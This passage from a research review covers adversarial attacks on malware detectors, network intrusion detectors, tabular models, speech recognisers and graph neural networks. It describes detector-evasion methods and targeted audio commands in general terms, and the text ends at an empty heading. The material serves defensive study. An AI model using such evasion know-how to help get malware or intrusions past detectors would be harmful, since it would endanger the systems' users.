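Researchers can move a defence from CIFAR-10 to Fashion-MNIST by retraining it on the new images. Adapting one from images to malware, network traffic or tabular data is harder. A program must still run after the attacker alters it, and the columns of a table often depend on each other. As a result, many small changes to a model's input produce inputs that could not occur in practice.

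### Feature space and problem space

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, formally distinguish the problem space, which contains real objects such as programs or recordings, from the feature space, which contains the lists of numbers that a model receives. A feature mapping φ turns an object z into its features, x = φ(z).

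For images, the input space and the feature space are practically the same. For software, the mapping from programs to features usually can't be reversed, because different programs may have the same features and some feature lists belong to no program. The mapping also has no gradient. An attacker who knows how the features should change must still search for an edit to the program that changes them that way.

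To measure how close an attack is to success, Pierazzi and colleagues use the function

f(x, t) = (highest score of any class other than t) − (score of class t)

where t is the class that the attacker wants. Suppose a detector gives a program a score of 3.1 for "malicious" and 1.2 for "harmless". With "harmless" as the target, f is 1.9, and the attack succeeds once f falls below zero. A feature-space attack looks for a change δ that makes f(x + δ, t) as low as possible, within rules such as "these features may only increase". A problem-space attack looks for a sequence of edits T to the object itself:

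find T such that f(φ(T(z)), t) < 0

The edited object T(z) must also meet four constraints:

| Constraint | Example for an image | Example for a program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Available transformations: the attacker can actually make the edits | Pixel values stay between 0 and 255 | The attacker can add code but not remove it |
| Preserved semantics: the object keeps its meaning or function | The picture shows the same thing | The malicious part still works |
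| Plausibility: the object looks genuine to a person | The picture looks like an ordinary photograph | The code looks as if a programmer wrote it |
| Robustness to preprocessing: the edits survive other processing | Compression doesn't erase the change | Removing unused code doesn't erase the change |

Keeping a perturbation small normally preserves an image's meaning and plausibility, but programs have no equivalent constraint. No algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave identically, so Pierazzi and colleagues treat a modified program's semantics as preserved if it passes a chosen set of tests. Checking its plausibility may require a human inspector.

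Edits to a real object also tend to change features that the attacker didn't mean to change, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, note that side effects follow no particular direction of the gradient, so they may help or hinder the attack.

### A network flow that cannot exist

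A flow is a series of packets between two computers. Suppose an intrusion detector describes each flow by three features, and one malicious flow has 10 packets, 5,000 bytes in total and a mean packet size of 500 bytes. An image-style attack treats these numbers as independent, like pixels. If the gradient points towards larger packets, the attack might raise the mean from 500 to 520 and leave the other two features unchanged.

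A flow of ten packets with a mean size of 520 bytes contains 5,200 bytes, so its total can't be 5,000. Changing the number of packets doesn't help, since 5,000 / 520 is about 9.6 and a flow can't have a fraction of a packet. No traffic could produce the altered numbers, even though they may fool the detector.

Raising the mean packet size of a real ten-packet flow by 20 bytes adds 200 bytes to its total size, which can cancel the attack's benefit. Suppose the detector's suspicion score falls by 0.02 for each extra byte of mean size and rises by 0.003 for each extra byte in total. Changing only the mean in the data lowers the score by 0.02 × 20 = 0.4. In the real flow, the extra bytes also add 0.003 × 200 = 0.6, so the score rises by 0.2 overall.

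Other features of network traffic also limit what an attacker can change. elShehaby and Matrawy point out that an attacker can't increase a yes-or-no flag that is already 1, and that some protocol numbers have no meaning. Some features describe the target computer's replies, which the attacker doesn't control.

### Attacks on Android malware

In 2017, Grosse and colleagues attacked Android malware detectors while limiting the total change to the features, much as image researchers do. Their method only added entries to an app's manifest, the file that lists things such as the permissions the app needs. According to Pierazzi and colleagues, these additions leave the app's behaviour intact, but a check for unused permissions could remove them before the detector runs.

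Pierazzi and colleagues found different faults in two other attacks on malware detectors. One left traces that simple tools could find without machine learning. The other may have changed what the apps did, which might explain why many of them failed after being altered. An experiment that measured only the detector's output would miss all of these problems.

Attacks are still possible under these constraints. Pierazzi and colleagues designed an attack to satisfy all four and tested it on a collection of about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018. It evaded DREBIN, a well-known Android malware detector, and a version that other researchers had hardened against attacks, so the vulnerability of image classifiers extends to this domain. Producing one altered app took a few minutes on average. They also concluded that a limit on the change in feature space, the counterpart of ε, matters less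 for attacks on real programs, which means the usual way of measuring vulnerability in image classifiers doesn't carry over to malware.

Few researchers had run such tests. Pierazzi and colleagues estimated that roughly 40 of the more than 1,600 papers on adversarial machine learning from the previous six years, or 2.5%, were about malware. Many of those 40 worked only in feature space.

### Training on unrealistic examples

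Adversarial training needs large numbers of adversarial examples, and realistic ones are slow to generate. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) found that PGD took an average of 0.002 seconds to alter the features of one Windows program. AIMED, which edits the program itself while keeping its malicious behaviour, took 45.3 seconds. At those speeds, generating 10,000 examples takes 20 seconds with PGD and more than five days with AIMED. Even MoEvA2, which works on features but follows rules written by an expert, took 36 seconds per example.

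Dyrmishi and colleagues therefore tested whether cheap, unrealistic examples could protect a model against realistic attacks. They compared three domains:

- For text, the realistic attacks were TextFooler and PWWS, another attack that uses synonyms. The unrealistic one was DeepWordBug, which misspells words. A spelling and grammar checker undid 87.4% of DeepWordBug's successful examples but only 7.3% of TextFooler's.
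- For botnet traffic, which comes from networks of hijacked computers, the realistic attack was FENCE. When FENCE changes one feature, it updates the related ones so that the rules of the data still hold. The unrealistic attack was PGD, and none of its examples obeyed the rules.
- For Windows malware, the realistic attack was AIMED, and the unrealistic examples came from attacks on the features.

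The results for text and botnet traffic were:

| Dataset | Realistic attack | Robust accuracy with ordinary training | After training on unrealistic examples | After training on realistic examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | TextFooler | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Tweet Offensive | TextFooler | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| AG News | TextFooler | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
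| Neris botnet | FENCE | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Rbot botnet | FENCE | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Virut botnet | FENCE | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |

On text, training on misspelled examples helped only a little. The comparison in the table favours the realistic examples, because TextFooler generated both those examples and the test attacks. PWWS is a fairer test because neither model had trained on it. Against it, training on misspellings gave 36% to 56% of the improvement that training on TextFooler gave. Quadrupling the number of misspelled examples didn't eliminate the difference.

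Training on unrealistic examples gave malware detectors little or no protection against the AIMED attack, however many examples Dyrmishi and colleagues used. For botnet detectors, it protected as well as training on realistic examples and did less harm to ordinary detection. The researchers measured ordinary detection by ROC AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random malicious flow above a random harmless one. On Virut botnet traffic, ROC AUC fell from 80.0% to 78.8% after training on unrealistic PGD examples and to 71.9% after training on realistic FENCE examples.

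The perfect botnet scores need some caution because Dyrmishi and colleagues computed robust accuracy on botnet flows alone, so a detector that called every flow a botnet would also score 100%. The ROC AUC can't rule this out because it doesn't depend on the detector's alarm threshold. On Rbot, the ROC AUC was only 63.5% before hardening, not far above the 50% of random guessing. Neris is the most informative case because its detector was good to begin with (97.5%) and FENCE had defeated it completely.

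Why would PGD be enough for botnets but not for malware? Dyrmishi and colleagues point to the direction and size of the changes. They measure size as

aggressiveness = distance from the original to the altered example / distance from the original to the nearest correctly classified example of the target class

On malware, the unrealistic changes were much smaller than AIMED's and went in different directions, which fits the poor result. But direction and size don't explain why the results for botnets and text differed. The directions of the realistic and unrealistic changes were about as similar on botnets as on text. Their sizes matched closely on text, where training helped only partly. On the Neris botnet data, FENCE's changes were four times as large as PGD's (0.49 against 0.12), yet training gave complete protection.

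How widely the examples are spread inside the network may matter more. TextFooler's altered versions of positive film reviews were 72% more spread out than DeepWordBug's, so training on misspellings may leave many weaknesses unfixed. The training procedures also differed between domains, and with only three domains any explanation is tentative. Anyone who wants to harden a model in a new domain with easily generated, image-style examples has to test whether they protect it against a realistic attack.

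### Rules in tabular data

In *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) found 53 papers that introduce attacks on models for tabular data. The papers appeared in 46 venues, with the five unpublished preprints counted as one venue. Nineteen papers concern cybersecurity, 5 concern finance, 5 concern other applications, and 24 propose attacks for tabular data in general. The number of new papers peaked in 2021.

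The review's count is narrow. It includes six papers from 2018 and 2019, while Adversa AI's percentages imply about 106 papers on records and 41 on network traffic by the end of 2019. The reviewers searched for the phrase "tabular data", so they could only find papers without that phrase by following citations. They accepted only papers with a new attack and excluded attacks that alter an object before its features are computed, which removes most problem-space work on malware.

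Researchers in this area do think about what is possible in reality. In 44 of the 53 papers they tried to make their altered rows feasible, but they did so to very different degrees. The review distinguishes three kinds of rule:

| Kind of rule | Example | Papers that apply it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Some features can't change | Date of birth | 33 |
| Each value must be valid | Age is a whole number from 0 to 120 | 38 |
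| Features must agree with each other | Total debt = mortgage debt + credit card debt | 28 |

Only 13 papers apply all three. The flow with a mean packet size of 520 bytes breaks only the rule that features must agree, so the methods in the other 25 papers could produce it. Even among the 28, some researchers use a generative model to learn the relations from data instead of writing them down. According to the review, up to 99% of the rows such models generated in one test broke the rules.

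Image research has shaped experiments on malware, network traffic and tabular data. Thirteen of the 19 attacks that use gradients adapt a method for images, and 34 of the papers use an image-style distance as part of the attacker's goal. This distance can be small even when a change alters the meaning of the input. For example, changing "employed" to "unemployed" in a loan application alters one feature, but the bank may then be right to refuse the loan.

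Kireev and colleagues, whose work the review covers, argue that attacks on tabular data shouldn't have to preserve the correct label. In their view, a threat is real whenever the attacker achieves their goal with a feasible change, even if that change alters the correct label. That makes sense for a bank that wants to know how people could exploit its system, but success rates measured this way may include cases in which the model made no mistake. Few papers measure the harm directly, though the review found one that counted the money a bank would lose.

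*TabularBench*, which Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy introduced in 2024, is an attempt at a common standard. It discards adversarial examples that violate the rules of the data, which can greatly lower an attack's measured success rate. If an attack fools a model on 90 of 100 rows but only 10 of those altered rows are valid, its success rate is 10%, not 90%. A low rate may only mean that the attack wasn't designed for the rules, so the same three researchers developed one that satisfies them. It first tries a fast gradient method, then runs a slower search on the rows where that fails. The 2025 review calls TabularBench a step in the right direction but says its scope is still limited.

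Defences have received less attention than feasibility. Only 19 of the 53 papers test an attack against any defence, and 18 of these use adversarial training or a variant. The review found one defence designed specifically for tables. It adds new columns computed from existing ones, so an attacker who changes the original columns without updating the new ones produces an inconsistent row. An adaptive attack could account for the new columns.

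### Intrusion detectors that change over time

Most attack experiments use a fixed model, but the operators of an intrusion detector may retrain it regularly because network traffic changes. elShehaby and Matrawy tested whether retraining makes attacks less effective. They trained three detectors on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a public dataset of network traffic, and retrained them each day on a random mixture of old and new records, with no adversarial examples. The attacker had full knowledge of the model on the first day, could change features directly, and used the gradients from that day to attack the later versions.

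Accuracy under PGD was:

| Detector | No attack | Gradients up to date | Gradients one day old | Gradients two days old |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully connected neural network | 99.7% | 75.0% | 94.6% | 92.9% |
| Convolutional neural network | 99.7% | 58.4% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
| Linear classifier (SVM) | 99.8% | 15.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

Accuracy is a misleading measure of what an intruder gains, because the researchers altered harmless flows as well as malicious ones. When the attack used up-to-date gradients, the convolutional network still caught 92.0% of malicious flows, and most of its errors were false alarms. The fully connected network caught only 50.1%, though it caught 89.6% after one day of retraining and 86.1% after two. With no attack, it caught practically all malicious flows.

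In research on images, this would be called a transfer attack from an old model to its successor. The results show that knowledge of an old model quickly becomes less useful to an attacker, at least over three days on this dataset. They don't show that retraining makes a detector robust, because all the attacks on the retrained models used old gradients, and an attacker with access to the new model could compute new ones. The linear classifier's complete recovery is surprising. Its new training data overlapped with the old, so one would expect its weights to change only partly and the old attack to keep some effect.

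elShehaby and Matrawy argue that getting new gradients would be difficult in practice. Outsiders normally can't see the output of an organisation's intrusion detector, which rules out most black-box attacks that rely on queries. The experiment itself gave the attacker more power than a real intruder would have, because it allowed changes to features that no real traffic could produce.

In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, a second paper from the same year, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) tested whether simpler detectors are harder to attack. They compared about 2,200 configurations of neural networks with one to five hidden layers and 12 to 123 features. On average, attacks succeeded more often against deeper networks and against networks that used more features, although networks with 12 features were sometimes easier to fool than those with 30.

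The best design had one hidden layer, about 30 features and ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input. With a perturbation budget of half a standard deviation per feature, attacks on it succeeded less than 30% of the time. They succeeded more than 50% of the time against deep ReLU networks with adversarial training, and almost always against deep networks with two other types of unit.

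The effect of extra features fits the argument of Goodfellow and colleagues that many small changes add up. The effect of depth seems to be the opposite of what Mądry and colleagues found on images, where larger networks were more robust to adversarial examples. In the comparison with adversarial training, the deep networks also used about four times as many features as the small one, so depth alone may not explain their poor results. The comparison also does not show how adversarial training would affect the small network.

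The attacks raise a more serious doubt. elShehaby and Matrawy themselves attribute the advantage of ReLU to gradient masking, in which the gradient gives the attacker little useful information. Many image defences that relied on gradient masking failed against adaptive attacks. All three attacks in the study (FGSM, PGD and a close relative of PGD) need gradients, whereas AutoAttack includes a method that uses only the model's output scores. The small network may therefore be much less robust than it appears. The attacks also did not follow the rules of network traffic, and the researchers leave realistic changes to future work.

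### The standard datasets and their faults

Evidence in the 2025 review suggests that research on tabular data as a whole is spread across many datasets, with no equivalent of MNIST. The 53 papers use 61 datasets, and more than half of the datasets appear in only one paper (the review gives the number as both 32 and 34). This makes results hard to compare, a problem that common image benchmarks solve.

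Research on network intrusion is more concentrated. The review lists 22 papers that use at least one of 12 network datasets. Eight use NSL-KDD and six others use CTU-13, so 64% use one of these two. That is close to the 73% of backdoor defences tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, though 22 papers are a small sample. A few research groups also account for much of the repetition. Three of the six CTU-13 papers share authors with the review, as do four of the five that use LCLD, a dataset of peer-to-peer loans. The botnet experiments on hardening also used CTU-13.

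The review is less useful for malware because it excluded attacks on the programs themselves. It lists only one paper that uses EMBER, a 2018 dataset with 2,381 features per Windows program, and has no entry for DREBIN's collection of Android apps, but malware researchers may still use either one often.

Many of the datasets are old. NSL-KDD is an improved version of a dataset from 1999, and CTU-13 dates from 2014. Twelve of the 61 datasets in the review came out before 2010, including one of flower measurements from 1936. The flower data is also a weak test of security because attackers have no obvious reason to manipulate it.

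Newer datasets can have errors too. In 2022, Liu and colleagues reported mistakes in the labels of CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and in how its features were computed. elShehaby and Matrawy used the original version for their retraining experiment and the corrected version for their comparison of network designs, so two papers that name this dataset may not use the same data. They found thousands of numbers stored as text in the original version, and a few extreme values that distorted whole features. In one packet-length feature, four records out of millions had values near 6,000, while nearly all the rest were below 1,500.

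Such outliers can affect measured robustness as well as accuracy. If a researcher scales each feature by its range and allows changes of up to 10%, four bad records raise the permitted change in packet length from 150 to 600, even though the stated budget is still 10%.

Traffic and malware also drift, so the patterns a model learned become less typical over time. Malware writers, for example, keep changing their code, partly to get past detectors. A fixed dataset can't be used to test how well a defence holds up under drift, and the retraining experiment covered only three days. Age matters less for CIFAR-10, because old photographs of cats are still valid examples of cats.

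## Experiments on speech recognition

Audio made up 4.1% of the attacked data in Adversa AI's sample. An attacker can freely change each number in a digital recording, like the pixels in an image, and the recording will still play. But many speech recognisers first convert the recording into other features, as malware detectors do with programs. Speech recognisers also output a sentence rather than one of a few fixed labels.

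### From sound to text

A digital recording is a list of numbers that trace a sound wave, typically 16,000 per second. Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020), in *SoK: The Faults in our ASRs*, a review of attacks on automatic speech recognition (ASR), describe how a typical recogniser turns these numbers into text:

1. Preprocessing finds the parts that contain speech and filters out high frequencies.
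2. Feature extraction cuts the sound into overlapping frames of about 20 milliseconds and calculates how much energy each contains at different pitches, on a scale that imitates human hearing. Engineers designed this calculation by hand.
3. A neural network outputs a probability for each character in each frame. It is usually a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one frame to the next.
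4. A decoder turns these probabilities into a sentence.

The decoder has to allow for people speaking at different speeds. DeepSpeech, an open-source recogniser that many attack researchers use, merges repeated characters and then deletes a special blank symbol, so the six-frame sequences "cc–aat" and "c–a–tt" both become "cat". The probability of a phrase is therefore a sum:

P(phrase) = sum, over all frame sequences that reduce to the phrase, of the product of their character probabilities

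Suppose a recording has two frames, each with a probability of 0.6 for "a" and 0.4 for the blank ("–"). The sequences "aa", "a–" and "–a" all reduce to "a", so the probability of the transcript "a" is 0.36 + 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.84. An attacker tries to raise this sum for the sentence they want the system to output.

A CIFAR-10 classifier chooses among ten labels, whereas the number of possible sentences grows exponentially with their length. Researchers therefore usually report the word error rate:

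word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words in the correct text

If someone says "turn off the light" and the recogniser writes "turn of the lights", two of the four words are wrong, so the word error rate is 50%. The rate can exceed 100% if the recogniser adds extra words.

### Making a recogniser write a chosen sentence

Carlini and Wagner (2018) ran a white-box attack on DeepSpeech in *Audio Adversarial Examples*. They took 100 recordings from Common Voice, a public dataset of sentences read aloud, and chose ten wrong sentences at random for each recording. The attack made DeepSpeech output the chosen sentence exactly in every case.

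They measured the perturbation in decibels:

distortion = 20 · log₁₀(largest value in the perturbation / largest value in the recording)

At −20 decibels (dB), the perturbation's peak is a tenth of the recording's, and at −40 dB it is a hundredth. The average was −31 dB, which they compare to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. Other goals required more or less distortion:

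| Goal | Distortion | Peak of the perturbation relative to the recording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speech recognised as another sentence | −31 dB | 2.8% |
| The same, with a simpler decoder and an improved attack | −38 dB | 1.3% |
| Classical music recognised as a sentence | −20 dB | 10% |
| Speech recognised as text at 50 characters per second, the maximum | −18 dB | 13% |
| Speech recognised as silence | Below −45 dB | Under 0.6% |

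The improved attack was reliable only against a decoder that picks the most likely character in each frame. The usual decoder, which compares many possible sentences, often produced a transcription close but not identical to the sentence the attacker chose.

FGSM, the one-step attack from image research, worked only partly on speech. It could make DeepSpeech mistranscribe a phrase, but could not make it output a chosen one. Following the gradient lowered the loss at first, but the loss soon levelled off. Carlini and Wagner attribute this to the feature calculation and the recurrent network, both of which are highly nonlinear. Goodfellow and colleagues' linearity explanation for adversarial images therefore doesn't account for targeted attacks on speech. Carlini and Wagner also noted that, as far as they knew, researchers had tested every existing defence only on images.

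### The listener and the room

A perturbation's size in decibels does not by itself determine whether people can hear it, because a loud sound can hide a quieter one of similar pitch, an effect called masking. The same perturbation may be inaudible during a loud vowel and obvious in the pause that follows. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues, 2018) used masking to conceal perturbations in an attack on Kaldi, another open-source recogniser.

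Abdullah, Warren and colleagues object to using L2 distance for audio, because a recording can sound jarring even when its L2 distance from the original is small. They suggest measures based on masking instead. Listening tests also have limits, since the results depend on the listeners' age, first language and hearing, and on the equipment.

A recording played through a loudspeaker picks up echoes, background noise and the faults of the microphone. Carlini and Wagner's adversarial examples stopped working when played this way. They could make examples that still worked after random noise was added or after MP3 compression, but the perturbations had to be about 10 dB louder for noise and 15 dB louder for MP3, or roughly three and six times the amplitude.

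The review by Abdullah, Warren and colleagues lists 18 attacks. In 12 of them, the altered recording sounds clean to a listener, but only three of these worked through the air, at distances of up to two metres. The other six use noise-like or inaudible signals, and five of them worked through the air, including one that used a laser to send commands to a microphone from 110 metres away. Attacks that use such signals exploit the microphone or the feature calculation more than the neural network, so defences developed for image classifiers may not address them.

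### Transfer attacks between speech recognisers

Transfer attacks often succeed on images. Abdullah, Warren and colleagues tested, under conditions that should have made such attacks easy, whether they also work on speech.

Researchers trained copies of DeepSpeech on LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobooks, with identical data and settings. Some copies differed only in the random seed, which determines a network's starting values, and others shared the same seed. The researchers then altered 98 recordings that all the copies transcribed correctly, producing 17,243 adversarial examples, each designed to make one copy output a command such as "open the door". None made another copy output the chosen command or even include it among its ten most likely transcriptions.

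A second experiment with PGD had the same result. The paper gives the number of examples as both 239,968 and 250,000. The rows of its table add up to 304,261, which differs from the printed total because that total omits one of the nine commands. None of the examples transferred, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion.

Some examples transferred when the target was a sentence that the recogniser already ranked near the top. When the target was the second most likely sentence, 6.5% of low-distortion examples and 40% of high-distortion ones transferred. For the third most likely sentence, the rates were 3% and 31%.

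There are many examples, but they all came from the same 98 recordings, one type of network and one dataset, so this evidence is narrower than it looks. The researchers also counted only exact matches with the chosen sentence, whereas many transfer attacks on images count as successful if the second model makes any mistake.

Abdullah, Warren and colleagues attribute the failure to tiny, unpredictable differences in how graphics processors carry out calculations, which make every trained network slightly different. This can't be the whole explanation, because separately trained image classifiers also differ, yet examples made on one copy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network still lowered the accuracy of another.

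### Which parts of the pipeline prevent transfer

A follow-up by Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues, *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, looked for causes in the pipeline itself. The researchers first removed parts of DeepSpeech one at a time, but the transfer rate stayed at 0% whatever they changed. They then built a much smaller recogniser, with about 250,000 parameters, for the spoken digits one to nine. The recordings came from Speech Commands, a collection of one-second clips of single words. They trained five copies of each version and measured how often an example made on one copy produced the chosen output on another:

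| Change to the small recogniser | Transfer rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 42% |
| One label for the whole recording, not a character for each frame | 99% |
| A convolutional layer in place of the recurrent one | 88% |
| Learned features in place of hand-designed ones | 60% |
| Pictures of handwritten digits in place of recordings | 19% |
| 30 words in place of 9 | 19% |
| Sequences of four digits in place of one | 4% |

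When the researchers flattened each picture into a line of 16,384 numbers and fed it to the speech pipeline, adversarial examples transferred less often than they did with sound. Image data therefore does not make transfer easier by itself. Making the recogniser output a single label, as an image classifier does, raised the transfer rate to nearly the 100% that the researchers measured between image models.

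The exact-match rule could explain much of the effect of sentence length. If each digit transferred independently 42% of the time, all four would transfer about 3% of the time (0.42⁴), close to the observed 4%. For a sentence of 15 words, the same calculation gives about two in a million. An attack could therefore transfer many individual words and still score zero.

The attack placed no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation, so the rates might be lower for changes that a listener wouldn't notice. A nine-word recogniser also differs greatly from a commercial one. Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues nevertheless predicted that real recognisers would probably remain resistant to transferred targeted attacks, because the features that block transfer also make recognisers accurate.

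### Large pretrained recognisers

That prediction did not hold for a newer type of recogniser. Models such as Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT first learn from large amounts of speech without transcripts, for example by predicting hidden parts of a recording, and developers then fine-tune them on a smaller amount of transcribed speech. Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, altered 85 LibriSpeech recordings using models of this type and tried them on 12 other recognisers. The perturbations were small, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 dB. (This ratio compares the overall size of the speech and the perturbation, not their peaks, and a higher number means a quieter perturbation.)

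| Recognisers under attack | Share of the chosen words output | Word error rate, capped at 100% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 pretrained on the same kind of data as the attacker's models | 50% to 81% | 100% |
| 2 pretrained on other or more varied data | 20% and 22% | 100% |
| 4 without this kind of pretraining | 6% to 8% | 63% to 91% |

This study gave partial credit for each correct word, so its percentages aren't directly comparable with the earlier zeros. But scoring can't explain the differences within the table, because every model was scored the same way. Accuracy doesn't explain them either. In a separate test, a pretrained model with a word error rate of about 11% was far more vulnerable to transferred examples than models of similar accuracy without pretraining.

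The last column also narrows the earlier finding, because the altered recordings caused errors in most words even on the four most resistant recognisers. Attacks that only damage the transcript can transfer easily, but attacks that produce a sentence of the attacker's choice rarely transfer between recognisers without this kind of pretraining.

Fine-tuning gives attackers a more direct route. Abdullah, Warren and colleagues suspected in 2020 that adversarial examples might transfer from a public model to a private one built on it, since fine-tuning changes a model only slightly. Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *TransferBreaker* with four public recognisers fine-tuned for Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. The attacker used the public model and never queried the private one. The private models' average word error rate rose from 16.4% to 92.6%, and the weakness persisted after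 fine-tuning on up to 1,000 hours of speech. The attack aimed only to spoil the transcript, so the result gives little evidence about whether attacks that make a model output a chosen sentence also transfer.

Training on more varied speech doesn't solve the problem. OpenAI trained Whisper, released in 2022, on up to about 680,000 hours of transcribed speech, and it copes unusually well with background noise. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, compared it under white-box attack with a SpeechBrain model trained only on LibriSpeech. The word error rates on 75 LibriSpeech recordings were:

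| Recogniser | No attack | Random noise as loud as the speech | PGD at 40 dB | PGD at 35 dB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SpeechBrain | 2.4% | 89.1% | 63.2% | 75.9% |
| Whisper small | 2.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% | 75.4% |
| Whisper large | 1.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% | 45.3% |

Whisper small performed much better than SpeechBrain in random noise, but almost the same as SpeechBrain under adversarial attack. An adversarial perturbation one hundredth the size of the speech degraded Whisper large's performance about as much as random noise at the same volume as the speech.

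Olivier and Raj also made Whisper output a chosen sentence in 53% to 100% of attempts, depending on the version. They used only 17 recordings, so each one shifts a rate by about six percentage points. They say they counted only attacks with a signal-to-noise ratio above 30 dB, but the average they report for the largest model is 26.6 dB, so some of the attacks counted as successes against it must have fallen below that threshold.

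### Defences and their cost

*Randomised smoothing*, a defence from image research, adds random noise to an input before the model processes it, which can drown out a carefully tuned perturbation. Whisper's tolerance of noise makes it a natural candidate. Olivier and Raj tried the defence on Whisper base with two amounts of noise:

| Defence | No attack | PGD at 40 dB | PGD at 35 dB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
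| None | 3.4% | 80.4% | 90.3% |
| Less noise (standard deviation 0.02) | 9.6% | 21.4% | 35.6% |
| More noise (standard deviation 0.03) | 18.9% | 27.8% | 37.6% |

Smoothing also works on speech, but at the better setting it nearly triples the error rate on ordinary recordings. More noise made every result worse. The test was brief and used one kind of attack. Smoothing's mathematical guarantees cover only changes within an L2 limit.

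Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, also found that smoothing made recognisers considerably more robust. Their second defence, which is specific to sound, passes each recording through a vocoder, a network that regenerates the speech. Even when the attacker targeted the vocoder and the recogniser together, the output differed greatly from the phrases the attacker had chosen.

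Researchers disagree about whether adversarial training is effective for speech. Abdullah, Warren and colleagues argued in 2020 that it would not be. It can lower accuracy on ordinary recordings, which users would notice. It may also fail against attacks that target the feature calculation, because an altered recording can produce almost the same features as a normal one, so the network would have nothing to learn from. They did not test this argument.

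Nafez and colleagues tested adversarial training against perturbations made on a public base model. Standard adversarial training helped, but the word error rate stayed too high for practical use. They got better results by generating the training examples on the fixed public model, as their attacker would.

Suppose the private model's gradient for three sound values is (2.0, −0.5, 0.1), and the attack computed on the public model raises all three by ε. The private model's loss rises by about ε × (2.0 − 0.5 + 0.1) = 1.6ε. An attacker with access to the private model would instead lower the second value, raising the loss by about 2.6ε. Standard adversarial training tries to reduce this 2.6ε increase, while the modified version reduces only the 1.6ε increase, which is easier but gives less protection if the attacker finds a better model to work with.

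Nafez and colleagues confirmed this weakness. An attacker who knew the defence could train a similar model on their own data, and examples made on that model still transferred. They therefore added training examples that combine the gradients of both models, which helped against the better-informed attacker but weakened protection somewhat against the simpler one. The complete method, which also keeps the network's internal values stable under attack, reduced the average word error rate under the simpler attack from 92.6% to 27.8%, still well above the undefended models' 16.4% on clean speech.

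### The speech datasets

Three public datasets supply most of the recordings in these experiments:

| Dataset | Contents | Experiments that use it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LibriSpeech | English audiobooks | Transfer between copies of DeepSpeech; attacks on pretrained recognisers and Whisper |
| Common Voice | Sentences read aloud in many languages | The first attacks on DeepSpeech with freely chosen sentences; attacks on Whisper's language detection |
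| Speech Commands | One-second clips of single words | The causes of failed transfer |

No one seems to have counted how often speech studies use each dataset, as was done for backdoor defences, so the datasets' shares are unknown. But *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (2022) reports that most research on attacks still used the same few baseline models, even though speech recognition had moved on to newer designs. As a result, tests on DeepSpeech suggested that speech recognisers generally resist attacks transferred from other models, but pretrained recognisers turned out not to.

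Relying on English recordings can also hide weaknesses. Multilingual versions of Whisper first detect which language someone is speaking. Olivier and Raj added perturbations at 45 dB to Common Voice recordings, which made the medium-sized model detect the wrong language. The word error rate rose by 16 to 60 percentage points for languages well represented in Whisper's training data, such as English and Italian, and exceeded 100% for Armenian and Lithuanian, which make up little of that data.

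## Experiments on graphs and game-playing agents

In the experiments on images, programs and recordings, the attacker alters the input the model classifies. On a graph, an attacker can change a model's answer about one account by altering a different account. In a game, an attacker can defeat a model by making legal moves. Graphs made up 3.2% of the attacked data in Adversa AI's sample, and agents 2.8%.

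### How a graph neural network classifies a node

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that connect them. In a citation graph, each node is a scientific paper, each edge is a citation, and a node's features record which words appear in the paper's abstract. The usual task is to predict the topic of every paper when people have labelled only a small share of them.

Papers mostly cite others on the same topic, so a graph neural network uses a paper's neighbours as well as its own words. The standard design, the graph convolutional network (GCN), computes each layer as

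H′ = σ(Â H W)

H holds the features of all the nodes, one row per node. Multiplying by Â roughly averages each node's features with those of its neighbours. W contains the parameters that training adjusts, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. A network with two layers averages twice, so its output for a node also depends on the neighbours' neighbours.

Suppose a simplified network counts the typical neural-network words and the typical theory words in each abstract. It averages the counts over a paper and its neighbours, then picks the topic with the higher average. An attacker adds one citation between the target and a theory paper:

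| | Neural-network words | Theory words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target paper | 3 | 1 |
| Its only neighbour | 2 | 1 |
| **Average before the attack** | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| New neighbour | 0 | 5 |
| **Average after the attack** | 1.67 | 2.33 |

The label changes from "neural networks" to "theory", although the target's abstract is unchanged. If the target had ten neighbours like its existing one, the attacker would need three such citations.

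An edge in a graph, such as a citation between two papers, either exists or doesn't, so an attacker can't change it by 0.03 the way they can brighten a pixel. The perturbation budget on a graph is therefore usually the number of edges added or removed, sometimes along with the number of words changed. Sun, Dou and colleagues (2018) write in their survey, *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data*, that these differences make it hard to apply lessons from images and text directly to graphs.

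### The first attacks on graphs

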